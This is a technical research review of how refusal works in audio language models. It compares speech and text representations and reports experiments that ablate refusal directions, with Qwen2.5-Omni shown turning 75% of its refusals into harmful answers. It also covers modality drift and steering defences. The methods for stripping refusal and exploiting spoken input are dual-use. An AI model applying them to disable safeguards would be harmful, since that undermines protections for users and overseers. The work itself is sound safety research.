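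Next, the researchers measured the margin between the probability of the correct answer and that of its strongest rival at each layer of Qwen2.5-Omni. On 233 questions that the model answered correctly only when they were typed, this margin was 0.135 higher for text than for speech, averaged over layers 23 to 28. On 107 questions that it answered correctly only when they were spoken, the margin was 0.230 higher for speech. Some difference was inevitable because the researchers had sorted the questions by outcome, but it is useful to know that the margins separated late, after the layers where speech and text had been most alike.

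One layer can represent the spoken and written versions of a prompt similarly while later layers still turn them into different outputs. Later layers could be amplifying a small difference that barely affects the similarity measure. They also take information from many positions, and speech has more of them than text. At the position that determines the answer, 90% of the model's attention covered 3.74 times as many tokens when the question was spoken as when it was written (median over heads in layers 23 to 28). Concentrating this attention more widened the gap between the scores of the two possible answers, regardless of which was correct, and Hsu and colleagues did not show that it improved accuracy.

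The equivalent for refusal would be a request that the middle layers represent as equally harmful in speech and text, but that produces a smaller refusal margin when spoken. Reasoning benchmarks may exaggerate this risk, because recognising a request for malware is unlikely to require a long chain of deductions. Most of Qwen2.5-Omni's loss on BIG-Bench Hard came from puzzles about chains of people who lie or tell the truth, where accuracy fell by 37.6 points. Accuracy on navigation questions did not fall.

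### A constant offset, a rotation and a loss of separation

General similarity scores do not tell us what happens to a refusal direction, because speech can differ from text in several ways. Suppose a typed request has activation t and its spoken version has activation

s = At + c

The vector c is an offset that is the same for every request. The matrix A can rotate, stretch or shrink the differences between requests. If typed harmful requests have average activation h and typed harmless ones have average b, the spoken averages are Ah + c and Ab + c. Their difference is

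(Ah + c) − (Ab + c) = A(h − b)

The offset cancels, however large it is, as long as it is the same for harmful and harmless requests. If A also leaves activations unchanged, the difference is still h − b, and the refusal directions fitted on text and audio are identical. If speech instead moves harmful requests by c₁ and harmless ones by c₂, the difference also contains c₁ − c₂, which can change the direction.

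An offset that cancels from this calculation can still affect the model's performance. Hsu and colleagues adjusted Qwen2.5-Omni's speech activations to have the same mean and spread as its text activations. Accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 62.3% to 46.8% when they did this at the input layer and to 61.2% at the last layer. Because they changed the spread as well as the mean, the offset alone may not explain the drop, but the result suggests the backbone has learned to process speech in its own region of activation space.

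A rotation can change the direction of h − b, so that the directions fitted on text and audio no longer match. Foo and Lee found a cosine of 0.76 between the two in Qwen2.5-Omni, which is consistent with a partial rotation, although some of the angle may come from estimating each direction from a limited sample. The text-fitted direction transferred almost completely to speech, but the audio-fitted direction had only 73% of the text-fitted direction's effect on typed requests.

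A loss of separation makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart along the direction, even if the direction itself stays the same. Suppose the average projections of typed harmful and harmless requests are 5 apart, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The AUROC is then about 0.96. If speech reduces the gap to 2 and the spread stays the same, the AUROC falls to about 0.76. Moving the threshold cannot restore this lost information, though it can correct for an offset.

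The measures used in alignment studies respond very differently to these changes:

| Change from text to speech | Refusal direction fitted on audio | Cosine of matched pairs | CKA | AUROC along text-fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | Same | Usually lower | Same | Same |
| Rotation of all activations | Usually turned | Usually lower | Same | Usually lower |
| Smaller gap along the refusal direction | Same | Almost the same | Almost the same | Lower |

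CKA is unaffected by offsets because it subtracts the average, and by rotations because they leave the similarities between positions unchanged. Speech and text could therefore have a CKA of 1 even if their refusal directions were at right angles. A smaller gap between harmful and harmless requests can also have little effect on CKA, since it may change only one direction among thousands. High alignment on ordinary questions makes it plausible that refusal carries over to speech, but establishing this requires measurements on harmful and harmless requests.

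### From similar activations to similar behaviour

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, argue that close alignment makes both safe and unsafe behaviour carry over from text to speech. They consider the whole distribution of activations for a set of typed requests, P_text, and for the same requests spoken aloud, P_audio. Their assumption is that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two is at most some small number δ. This divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart:

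KL(P_audio ‖ P_text) ≤ δ

Let p_text and p_audio be the probabilities of an unsafe answer to typed and spoken requests. The assumption then implies

|p_audio − p_text| ≤ √(δ/2)

The proof relies on the later layers being the same for both inputs. These layers assign each activation a probability of an unsafe answer. Because this probability is between 0 and 1, its average can differ between two distributions by no more than their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give the same event. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(δ/2).

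If δ is 0.02 and the model answers 5% of typed requests unsafely, it can answer at most 15% of the spoken ones unsafely. The same limit applies to a typed prompt that defeats the model's refusal, so with good alignment between speech and text, the spoken version would defeat it too. Once δ reaches 2, the bound allows any difference between the two probabilities.

Chen and colleagues estimated that the divergence in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was large in early layers and smaller in the middle and late ones. At the final layer, the estimates for three sets of adversarial prompts were 0.02, 0.22 and 3.33. In InteractiveOmni, another open model, all three were above 3. For plain harmful requests, the estimate in Qwen2.5-Omni could also fall below 2, which led Chen and colleagues to suggest that text defences may carry over to speech.

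The behaviour of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B partly supports this. On 100 plain harmful requests, the average harmfulness of its answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.02 for text and 0.04 for speech. But the share of replies without a recognised refusal phrase rose from 2% for text to 20% for speech. The model remained safe but refused less explicitly, which the harmfulness scores alone would not show.

The estimates do not establish that the theorem's assumption holds. Chen and colleagues first compressed the activations to 15 dimensions, which can reduce the divergence between distributions but not increase it, so the divergence between the full activations could be much larger. The theorem also requires the output to depend on the input only through the activations being compared. An activation at a single position cannot meet this requirement for a whole reply, because later words also depend on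 activations at other positions.

The assumption is also stricter than refusal transfer requires. Two normal distributions with the same spread and means two standard deviations apart have a divergence of exactly 2. A constant offset of that size makes the bound useless but leaves the refusal direction unchanged. Chen and colleagues describe close alignment as sufficient for transfer, not necessary, so a large divergence does not show that refusal fails to carry over.

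### What t-SNE plots can show about refusal

Some researchers propose that models give unsafe answers to speech because audio bypasses the features that make them refuse text. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* says that audio in Audio Flamingo 3 lands in a region "distant from the text-aligned refusal boundary", and attributes this to the model's encoder and projector. Two-dimensional plots of activations seem to support the idea.

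Yang and colleagues made such plots for 350 harmful questions and 350 harmless counterparts, using the last activation in the final layer. In Qwen-Audio, typed harmful and harmless questions formed distinguishable groups, while the spoken ones were mixed. In Qwen2-Audio, text and speech formed a single cluster. Spoken harmful and harmless questions still had a visible boundary between them, but it was tighter than for text. Yang and colleagues suggest that these patterns explain why both models were less safe with spoken questions, and why Qwen2-Audio was the safer of the two.

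The plots use t-SNE, which keeps near neighbours in the original space close together on the page. It does not preserve directions, and distances between clusters have no reliable meaning. A constant offset between speech and text could put them in separate clusters even if their refusal directions were identical. Harmful and harmless questions could also look mixed on the page while remaining separable along one direction among thousands. The choice of questions makes this mixing more likely. For example, one harmful question is how to manufacture illegal drugs and its harmless counterpart is how to prevent their manufacture, so the two may be neighbours because they share a topic.

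The final layer is also a poor place to look for causes. Its last activation determines the first word of the reply, so if the model is about to answer a harmful question, that activation will be suited to answering. Harmful and harmless questions would then look alike because the model failed to refuse, whatever caused the failure earlier. The choice of layer matters in Qwen2-Audio, where Hsu and colleagues found almost no alignment between speech and text in the middle layers, with CKA no higher than 0.13, but a CKA of 0.45 or 0.66 at the final layer, depending on the benchmark. The single cluster in the plot may therefore appear only in the last few layers.

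Testing the sidestepping claim requires the direction fitted on text. If speech avoided the features behind text refusal, spoken harmful and harmless requests would have similar projections onto that direction, and removing it would barely change the refusal margin. Foo and Lee found that removing it had a large effect in Qwen2.5-Omni, which rules out complete sidestepping in that model. They did not test Qwen-Audio, so the question remains open for that model.

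## Removing a text-fitted direction while the model hears a request

Foo and Lee published the most direct test of this question in September 2026. They looked for the parts of an audio language model where refusal depends on the difference between harmful and harmless spoken requests. Then, in one model, they replaced the direction fitted on speech with one fitted on typed prompts and compared the effects.

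### The recordings and the intervention

The 588 harmful requests come from three standard text benchmarks (498 from AdvBench, 79 from HarmBench and 11 from JailbreakBench) and cover 14 categories of harm. A text-to-speech system read each one aloud, word for word. Foo and Lee paired every harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, they paired a request to write malware with a question about how incident responders contain it. Without this pairing, the fitted direction might simply separate one topic from another, such as malware from cooking. However, the harmless prompts came from templates, while the harmful ones are ordinary commands, and this difference in form matters a great deal.

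A direction can also look effective because researchers test it on the kinds of request used to fit it. Foo and Lee therefore fitted directions on some categories and tested them on others. In the main split, they held out four categories (drugs, cybercrime, biological and chemical harm, and fraud), which gave 238 test pairs. They also held out each of the 14 categories in turn except drugs, which had only four pairs, too few for a separate test. This gave 584 test pairs in total.

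They measure the effect as the change in the refusal margin, which compares refusal and compliance openers at the first token of the reply. The refusal list includes "I", which could also begin a helpful answer, such as one starting "I think". But in the replies that Foo and Lee collected from Qwen2.5-Omni, all 300 refusals opened with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I".

After removing the direction, Foo and Lee rescale the activation to its original length. This changes little when the direction makes up a small part of the activation. If the cosine between the two is 0.3, for example, rescaling lengthens what remains by about 5%. They estimated the direction r at the last template token but removed it at every position, including those of the audio vectors. They removed it at only one layer per run, whereas *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*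 removes it at all layers. A small effect is therefore harder to interpret than a large one, because a later layer can add the signal back.

### Large effects in the backbone, almost none at the projector

The table shows how much ablation changed the margin on harmful speech in Qwen2.5-Omni, whose backbone has 28 layers.

| Where the direction was removed | Four unseen categories | One unseen category at a time |
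|---|---|---|
| Projector, one direction | −0.013 | −0.005 |
| Projector, 16 directions | −0.14 | not tested |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 | −3.29 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 | −7.53 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 | not tested |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 | −4.96 |

At layer 16, removing the text-fitted direction lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25. A margin of 6.85 means that refusal openers are more than 900 times as likely as compliance openers, and a margin of −0.25 means that they are slightly less likely. The effect was strongest from layer 15 to layer 18 and still about half its maximum at layer 26, so layer 16 is representative of a broad band of layers. Removing random directions changed the margin by no more than 0.02 at any site.

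The model does use the sound, despite the tiny effect at the projector. This needed checking because *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) found that eight audio models kept 60–72% of their benchmark accuracy when they received no audio. When Foo and Lee set the encoder's whole output to zero on 16 clips, the margin fell by 4.7. Removing one direction at layer 16 lowered it more, even though a model that hears nothing has no request to refuse. Zeroing the encoder probably had the smaller effect because a reply such as "I'm sorry, I didn't catch that" opens with a token on the refusal list.

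Harm may also be hard to find at the projector because no single vector there represents it yet. The projector's output follows the order of the sound, and the word "malware" occurs in both the harmful request and its harmless partner. The requests differ in how their words combine, which the backbone's attention layers have not yet computed. Foo and Lee also had to average the projector's vectors over each clip to fit a direction, which discards word order. They acknowledge that they could have missed a distributed or position-specific signal in the front end. Their attempt to remove a direction inside the encoder was uninformative, because only 2–3% of the removed component would have survived the encoder's final normalisation and pooling anyway.

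They next tested how much of the layer 16 effect comes down to one number per request. They recorded the request's projection on r at the last token, a = x · r, removed the direction as before, and then added the same amount, a r, at every position. Recovery is the share of the lost margin that returns:

recovery = (G after restoring − G after ablation) / (G originally − G after ablation)

The average was 0.95, compared with 0.00 for a random direction. Ablation had removed a different amount at each position, but restoring the last token's value at every position brought back nearly all of the margin, so the variation across positions contributes little. Adding the direction to harmless requests, scaled to the average distance between harmful and harmless activations, raised their margin by 7.24, almost exactly as much as ablation lowered it for harmful requests.

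### A text-fitted direction applied to speech

All of these results use directions fitted on speech. To test transfer, Foo and Lee passed the same prompts to the backbone of Qwen2.5-Omni as typed tokens, bypassing the front end, and fitted a direction at layer 16 from those activations. On speech, removing this text-fitted direction had 0.99 times the effect of removing the audio-fitted one. On text, removing the audio-fitted direction had only 0.73 times the effect of removing the text-fitted one. The two directions were about 40 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.76).

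A two-dimensional example shows how transfer can be nearly complete across such an angle. Suppose the refusal margin depends only on the first coordinate of the activation. Harmless requests are at (0, 0), whether typed or spoken, and typed harmful requests average (10, 0). Spoken harmful requests average (7.6, 6.5), because they also differ from the harmless recordings in a way that doesn't affect refusal. The text-fitted direction is then (1, 0), the audio-fitted direction is (0.76, 0.65), and their cosine is 0.76.

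Removing the text-fitted direction from the spoken average leaves (0, 6.5), and removing the audio-fitted direction leaves (0, 0). Both ablations reduce the first coordinate from 7.6 to 0, so they have the same effect on the margin. For typed requests, removing the text-fitted direction from (10, 0) also reduces the first coordinate to 0, but removing the audio-fitted direction leaves about (4.2, −4.9), a reduction of only 58% in the first coordinate.

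This simple picture, which leaves out the rescaling, predicts ratios of 1.00 and 0.58. Foo and Lee measured 0.99 and 0.73. The picture explains the transfer to speech and which way the asymmetry runs. But it underestimates how well the audio-fitted direction works on text, so the part of that direction not shared with the text-fitted one must have some relevance to refusal. Some of the 40-degree angle between the two directions may also be estimation error, since both come from a few hundred prompts.

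Work on text models supports the idea that the angle between two directions is a poor guide to their effects. Joad and colleagues decomposed their refusal directions into features using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent each activation as a combination of a few recurring features. Directions for different kinds of refusal shared a core set of features, which would explain why steering along any of them had such similar results. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, constructed a refusal direction at right angles to the usual one and found that removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

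Directions separated by a large angle can also differ in function. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (November 2026) fitted one direction in Gemma-2-9B for refusing harmful requests and another for refusing questions about the model itself. The cosine between them was 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees, and removing each one mainly reduced the kind of refusal it was fitted to. Only an intervention can therefore settle whether a direction transfers from text to speech.

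On this evidence, an auditor measuring how far Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals depend on such a direction could fit it on typed prompts, which are cheaper to produce than recordings, with almost no loss on speech. A direction fitted on audio would understate the dependence for text requests by about a quarter. Foo and Lee give no confidence interval for either ratio, but a gap of 0.26 on 238 pairs is unlikely to be only noise, given the narrow intervals for their other layer 16 results.

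Research on languages has found a more extreme asymmetry. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed a direction fitted on English prompts while text models processed harmful requests in 13 other languages. The models complied far more often in all 13, including Yoruba, where safety training had already worked badly and Gemma-2-9B's compliance rose from 57% to 87%. Directions fitted on German, Chinese and Thai also worked. But *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that directions fitted on Bashkir and Tajik had no measurable effect on any language, including their own, while the English direction worked on both.

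The outcome in these studies seems to depend on the quality of the source. A language in which the model seldom refuses gives a weak or noisy direction, but refusals in that language can still depend on a direction fitted on another language. Qwen2.5-Omni refused every harmful spoken request in Foo and Lee's baseline test, so speech was not a weak source for that model. Nobody has reported this experiment in an audio model that refuses typed requests but often answers spoken ones. A text-fitted direction would be the more promising choice there, and the gap between the two ratios might be much wider.

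### How much of the effect comes from templates

The most serious objection is that the harmless prompts came from templates and the harmful ones did not, so the fitted direction may partly represent the difference between ordinary commands and templates. Foo and Lee measured this by refitting the direction at layer 16 with harmless prompts from XSTest. The effect of ablation fell from −7.10 to −1.79, about half their threshold of 3.55 for counting a layer as causally important. They conclude that the −7.10 effect depends on the design of the matched pairs and not on harmful content alone.

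*XSTest* (2023) is a demanding replacement because its 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, were written by hand to resemble unsafe ones. A model may lean towards refusing them, which would bring the harmless average closer to the harmful one and leave less of the refusal signal in the fitted direction. Foo and Lee found evidence of this tendency. With two other synthetic voices, removing their original direction lowered the margin by 2.86 and 2.93 on safe XSTest prompts, about 40% of the drop on the unsafe prompts written to contrast with them (6.75 and 7.58). So −1.79 may underestimate the drop. On the other hand, the refit didn't completely remove the difference in form, because every XSTest prompt is a question and the harmful prompts are commands.

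Another control casts doubt on the smaller figure. Foo and Lee fitted a direction between two sets of harmless prompts for each of eight splits. Removing these directions changed the margin by 0.47 on average, much less than 7.10, but the largest change was 1.89, slightly more than the effect of the direction fitted with natural prompts. The researchers had specified this check in advance and judged its result ambiguous.

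After the refit, the layers still ranked in the same order by their effect on the margin. With natural harmless prompts, ablation at layer 8 changed the margin by only −0.03, about one-sixtieth of the effect at layer 16. The finding that the margin depends much more on the middle of the backbone than on early layers is therefore more reliable than any particular number in the table.

Foo and Lee computed 0.99 and 0.73 with the templated prompts, which makes these figures harder to interpret as evidence of transfer. The templates were the same in text and speech, so a direction that partly encodes them would carry over even if the refusal signal did not. The template component would still have to affect the refusal margin to count, which limits how much of the result it could explain. Repeating the transfer test with natural harmless prompts would be an obvious way to check this and would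 take fairly little work.

### Whether the model is refusing its own transcript

Every clip is a synthetic voice reading a text prompt word for word, so the shared wording alone might make the spoken and typed directions interchangeable. To test this, Foo and Lee had a language model paraphrase some of the requests. They kept only paraphrases that scored at least 4 out of 5 for preserving the intent in a separate check. The paraphrase and the original also had to share less than 30% of the distinct words in the two versions combined. Foo and Lee fitted the direction on 541 other pairs and removed it while the model heard 47 paraphrased requests. The effect was 0.75 times as large as for the same 47 requests in their original wording (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.84).

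So the direction does not depend mainly on particular phrases. The loss of a quarter could mean that wording matters somewhat, or that the paraphrases were less blunt and produced weaker refusals. This check concerns the audio-fitted direction, and the researchers did not report the transfer ratio for paraphrased speech.

Paraphrasing cannot rule out an internal transcript, because the backbone could recover the words of a paraphrase as easily as those of the original. Billa, as well as Sternberg and colleagues, found such transcripts in other speech models, though Sternberg and colleagues note that the transcripts' strength varies by model.

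If refusal depends on such a transcript, noisy recordings would be a harder test of transfer. In Billa's tests with background chatter as loud as the speaker, audio models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points of accuracy on two text-based tasks, more than a system that first transcribed the speech with Whisper did. Foo and Lee used only clean speech. They found the same contrast between layer 16 and the projector with three more synthetic voices, but did not test recorded human speech.

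DeSTA2.5 receives a written transcript along with the audio vectors. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the transcript as optional in *DeSTA2.5-Audio*, but Foo and Lee included it in their tests. Removing a direction from the audio adapter's output changed the margin by only −0.07, compared with −6.03 at layer 20 of the backbone. But the transcript bypasses the adapter, so removing every trace of harm from the audio vectors would still leave the harmful request in plain text. The DeSTA2.5 results are better treated as a check that the method works on a text model than as evidence about refusal of spoken requests.

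### Evidence from the other models

Foo and Lee measured transfer from text to speech only in Qwen2.5-Omni. In the other four models they removed audio-fitted directions, which shows where the margin depends on such a direction but not whether removing a text-fitted one would have the same effect. These locations are similar across models. Ablation at the link between audio and backbone changed the margin by −0.004 in Voxtral and +0.40 in Ultravox, while the largest changes from ablation in the backbone were −5.56 and −7.69, respectively.

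The best layer for a transfer test may differ between models. In *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, Chen, Huang and Lee (2026) replaced recordings with silence and copied activations from the normal run into the silent one, layer by layer, to find where this restored the correct answer. In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, activations at the text positions had almost no effect until about layer 18. In DeSTA2.5 the effect grew gradually and levelled off after layer 15, and in Voxtral it appeared in early layers. The questions concerned properties such as the speaker's emotion or an animal's call, so the relevant layers may be different for harmful words. In all the models the last token had the strongest effect, which supports measuring refusal there.

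Other work shows that activation steering can change refusal in audio models, but it doesn't test this kind of transfer. In *AOR-Bench*, steering three open models away from unnecessary refusals also made them refuse fewer harmful requests. *SARSteer*, a defence for audio models, reports that steering methods taken from text models fail on audio input. That result concerns adding vectors, so it doesn't contradict the success of removing one.

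The text-fitted direction for Qwen2.5-Omni came from typed prompts given to the audio model's own backbone, whose weights had changed during audio training. The result therefore doesn't show that a direction fitted on the original Qwen2.5 text model would transfer equally well.

### From a lower margin to a harmful answer

Changing the first token might not change the rest of the reply, so Foo and Lee let the models write up to 512 tokens after ablation. They then used a HarmBench classifier to judge whether replies that had been refusals were now harmful answers.

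| Model | Harmful spoken requests refused before ablation | Margin before ablation | Change in margin (layer) | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 (16) | 75% |
| Voxtral | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 (18) | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 (20) | 24% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 (20) | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 (20) | 0% |

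Voxtral and Audio Flamingo 3 failed a test Foo and Lee had set in advance, which required refusing at least 70% of harmful requests and answering at least 80% of harmless ones. The change in Audio Flamingo 3's margin is also not comparable with the other models' changes, because the researchers fitted and tested its direction on the same 41 refused prompts. They left out a sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, because it refused so rarely.

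Starting margins explain part of the spread. Subtracting the change from the starting value leaves Qwen2.5-Omni at about −0.3 and Voxtral at −1.5, where compliance openers are more likely. Ultravox would still be at 5.4 and DeSTA2.5 at 2.2, so both would usually open with a refusal. These estimates are rough because the two sets of numbers come from separate runs. They also don't fully match the ranking of models by harmful answers. Voxtral ends up with a lower margin than Qwen2.5-Omni but gave fewer harmful answers, and Ultravox keeps a higher margin than DeSTA2.5 but gave more.

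The margin is least informative near zero, where Qwen2.5-Omni's margins fall after ablation. Its sign matched the judges' labels on 81% of all 180 replies and on 97% of those with a margin above 3 or below −3, but on only 70% of the replies after ablation. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports a similar mismatch in multiple-choice tests, where the option favoured by Llama-2-7B-Chat's first-token probabilities differed from the one in its written answer 51.4% of the time.

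Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 may still depend on the direction to refuse, despite their low figures. Foo and Lee removed it at only one layer, and later layers may have restored enough of it for the models to refuse. Removing it at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues did in text models, would better test whether these two models can refuse spoken requests without it.

### Readable at layer 8, but with little effect

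At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, the fitted direction separated harmful from harmless speech almost perfectly, but removing it there barely changed the margin. The separation is less impressive than it looks, because the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests, and the harmless ones had templated wording that would have made them easy to recognise. Still, the layer clearly contained information that distinguished the two groups.

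A network can contain information that it doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes models trained on strings of nested brackets. Probes could read three properties of the string from these models, but only one affected the output. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that detects true statements in Gemma-2-9B. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, while removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed 6%.

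The model may also use the information at layer 8 if the ablation failed to remove it. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a simple example in which an activation stores the same value twice, as (y, y). If a probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy disables the probe, but a new probe and the rest of the network can still read the second. In small models that tracked brackets and binary strings, Jiang found that refitted probes recovered their original accuracy after ablation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the same for a text model's representation of which language it is reading.

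Jiang then removed probe directions one after another until no linear probe did better than chance. Relative accuracy fell by 71% and 89% in two pretrained models, compared with less than 3% after removing the same number of random directions. Single-direction ablation had made these representations seem unimportant, but most of the models' task performance depended on them. The same procedure at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni could show whether refusal depends on information that Foo and Lee's ablation didn't remove.

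Scale is a more mundane possible explanation. AUROC depends only on the order of the projections, so it can be perfect even when harmful and harmless requests lie very close together. If the gap is small at layer 8 and later layers enlarge it, ablation at layer 8 removes little. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes the related point that deleting a component means moving it some distance, and that the effect depends on how far.

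Later layers might also restore the refusal signal after it is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer often compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) confirmed this for individual parts of attention layers, but described the repair as imperfect and noisy. If layers 9 to 15 of Qwen2.5-Omni rebuild the refusal signal from other information, removing it at layer 8 alone would do little to reduce refusals.

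Foo and Lee tested this by removing each layer's own direction at layers 8 to 15 together. The margin fell by 6.01, which is 85% of the effect of layer 16 alone in the same run, while removing random directions at all eight layers changed it by about −0.01. The result is consistent with repair, but layers 14 and 15 could also explain it. Removing the direction at layer 14 alone lowers the margin by 2.51, and layer 15 is in the band where a single ablation already has a large effect. Removing only the directions at layers 8 to 13 would distinguish between the two explanations.

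## Weaker refusal signals in speech: modality drift and tone of voice

Foo and Lee's ablations indicate that Qwen2.5-Omni relies on much the same direction to refuse typed and spoken requests. The signal along that direction could still be weaker for speech, because of an offset, a loss of separation or both. Two numbers distinguish these changes. Let H and B be the average projections of harmful and harmless requests onto a text-fitted direction:

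displacement = B(speech) − B(text)

remaining gap = [H(speech) − B(speech)] / [H(text) − B(text)]

Suppose typed requests average 5.2 when harmful and 0.2 when harmless, and spoken ones average 1.7 and −0.8. The displacement is −1, because the harmless average falls by 1, and the remaining gap is 0.5, because the distance between the two averages halves from 5 to 2.5. Studies of models that accept images, video or sound report both kinds of change, but the most detailed measurements come from images.

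### Drift in models that read images

Modality drift is the average displacement of activations when the same content arrives as an image or audio instead of text. Researchers first studied its effect on refusal in vision-language models, which attach an image encoder to a text backbone much as audio models attach a speech encoder. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, examined LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They paired each request that included a picture with a version in which a written caption replaced the picture. The drift for one request is the difference between its two activations at the last token:

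m = x(image) − x(caption)

They also computed a safety direction s from text alone, by subtracting the average activation for harmful requests from the average for harmless ones. This is a refusal direction with its sign reversed, so a positive cosine between m and s means the picture moved the request's activation towards the harmless side.

The cosine was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the models answered and below 0.2 for those they refused. This comparison probably overstates the effect of drift, because the researchers had sorted the requests by outcome, and the last token's activation partly reflects the coming answer. A second result, which avoids that problem, is that harmful typed requests also moved towards the harmless side when a blank image accompanied them, so the presence of an image alone has some effect. Savoldi and colleagues' finding that silence can make Voxtral answer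 more harmful typed requests may have a similar explanation.

Adding images displaced the requests and also removed much of the separation between harmful and harmless ones in these models. A probe trained on text classified about 90% of text requests correctly but only about 60% of requests with images, and it labelled about 70% of the harmful requests with images as safe. A new probe trained on requests with images reached only about 65% accuracy, whereas it should have returned to about 90% if images had simply moved every request by the same amount.

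Zou and colleagues' correction, ShiftDC, removes the part of the drift that lies along s and keeps the rest:

x′ = x(image) − (m · s / ‖s‖²) s

The corrected activation has the same projection onto s as the activation for the caption. In effect, the safety signal comes from the caption and everything else comes from the picture. When harmful text appeared inside an image, ShiftDC lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate from 69.3% to 39.7%, below the model's 49.2% rate for plain text. The model's score on a visual perception test did not change.

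A version for speech would need a transcript in place of the caption. A transcript is easier to get than a good image description, but needing one makes the correction less useful, since a developer who already has a transcript could run an ordinary text monitor on it.

### Measuring drift from the origin or from text

A 2026 study of newer vision-language models seems to contradict this work, because it found that images pushed harmless inputs towards refusal. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, fitted refusal directions on typed prompts and then asked models to caption safe and unsafe images. In Gemma3-4B, both kinds of image had activations with a high cosine to the refusal direction r. The researchers measured the difference between them with a separation score:

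Sep = average cos(x, r) for unsafe images − average cos(x, r) for safe images

It was close to zero for Gemma3 and only slightly higher for Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5.

The two findings are compatible because they use different reference points. Zou and colleagues compared image requests with the boundary between harmful and harmless text, while a cosine is measured from the origin, where every activation is zero. If the text boundary lies at 2.7 along r, an image request with a projection of 2 has a positive cosine with r but still falls on the harmless side. A high cosine also does not imply a tendency to refuse, since Gemma3 refused 0.1% of the safe images without steering.

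The common component becomes a problem when someone tries to strengthen refusal. D'Incà and colleagues first steered with a rule that enlarges whatever component an activation already has along r:

x′ = x + α (x · r) r

If every image has a large positive component, this rule pushes safe and unsafe images alike towards refusal. The researchers' method, MARS, therefore first subtracts the average activation for images filled with random colours, which carry the effect of having an image but no meaning. It then steers only if the remaining projection is positive. The subtraction reduced the steered Molmo2-8B's refusals from 99.2% to 7.3% for safe images and from 97.1% to 68.1% for unsafe ones. Before any steering, the model refused only 0.2% of the unsafe images, so a direction fitted on text could produce selective refusals of images once the researchers had corrected for drift.

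MARS also worked on video, but unevenly across models. On unsafe videos with harmless-looking prompts, Qwen3-VL's refusal rate rose from 28.8% to 88.2%, while InternVL 3.5's rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%. D'Incà and colleagues did not test sound. The obvious replacement for the coloured images would be recordings of silence or meaningless noise, but speech may cause a drift that silence does not.

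Subtracting the average also raised the separation score in all three models where the researchers measured it, but this does not show that images had brought the two groups closer together. Subtracting the same vector from every activation leaves the gap between the groups' average projections unchanged. It can still change cosines a great deal, because a cosine also depends on the activation's length. In the table's example, r = (1, 0) and every activation contains a common component of (20, 0).

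| | Unsafe | Safe | Gap in projection | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | (22, 1) | (18, 1) | 4 | 0.0005 |
| After subtracting (20, 0) | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) | 4 | 1.79 |

The same two groups look almost identical by cosine but clearly different by projection, so a constant offset alone can produce a low separation score.

### Safety Geometry Collapse

Guo, Guo and colleagues (May 2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, make the most direct case that drift, the shift in activations caused by non-text inputs, weakens refusal across modalities. They compared the direction of this drift with a text-aligned refusal direction. They report that non-text inputs reduce the usable separation between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction, which they measure with a metric they introduced, conditional refusal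 separability. Inputs with stronger drift had weaker separability and higher attack success rates.

This association could arise without drift causing the failures. A model may struggle to understand a noisy recording or a crowded picture, and the same difficulty could both displace the activations and hide the harmful meaning. Guo and colleagues therefore intervened on the drift itself. With d as the estimated drift direction and a fixed strength λ, a correction of this kind has the form

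x′ = x − λd

Counteracting the drift restored separability and made the models safer, which is better evidence that drift contributes to unsafe answers than the association alone.

It is less obvious how subtracting the same vector from every activation could restore the separation between harmful and harmless inputs, since the subtraction cannot widen the gap between their projections at that layer. One possible explanation is that the measure depends on the length of activations, as the separation score does. Another is that the gap widens in later layers, which respond differently to activations in different regions. These layers may recover the distinction once the activations return to the region that text normally occupies.

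Guo and colleagues' observations partly support recovery in later layers. After the correction, the models regained their ability to recognise and refuse harmful inputs as processing continued, which the researchers call self-rectification. The information needed for refusal must therefore have survived the drift, even though the later layers had not been using it. This is more hopeful than the result for LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, where even a new probe could barely distinguish the two kinds of image request.

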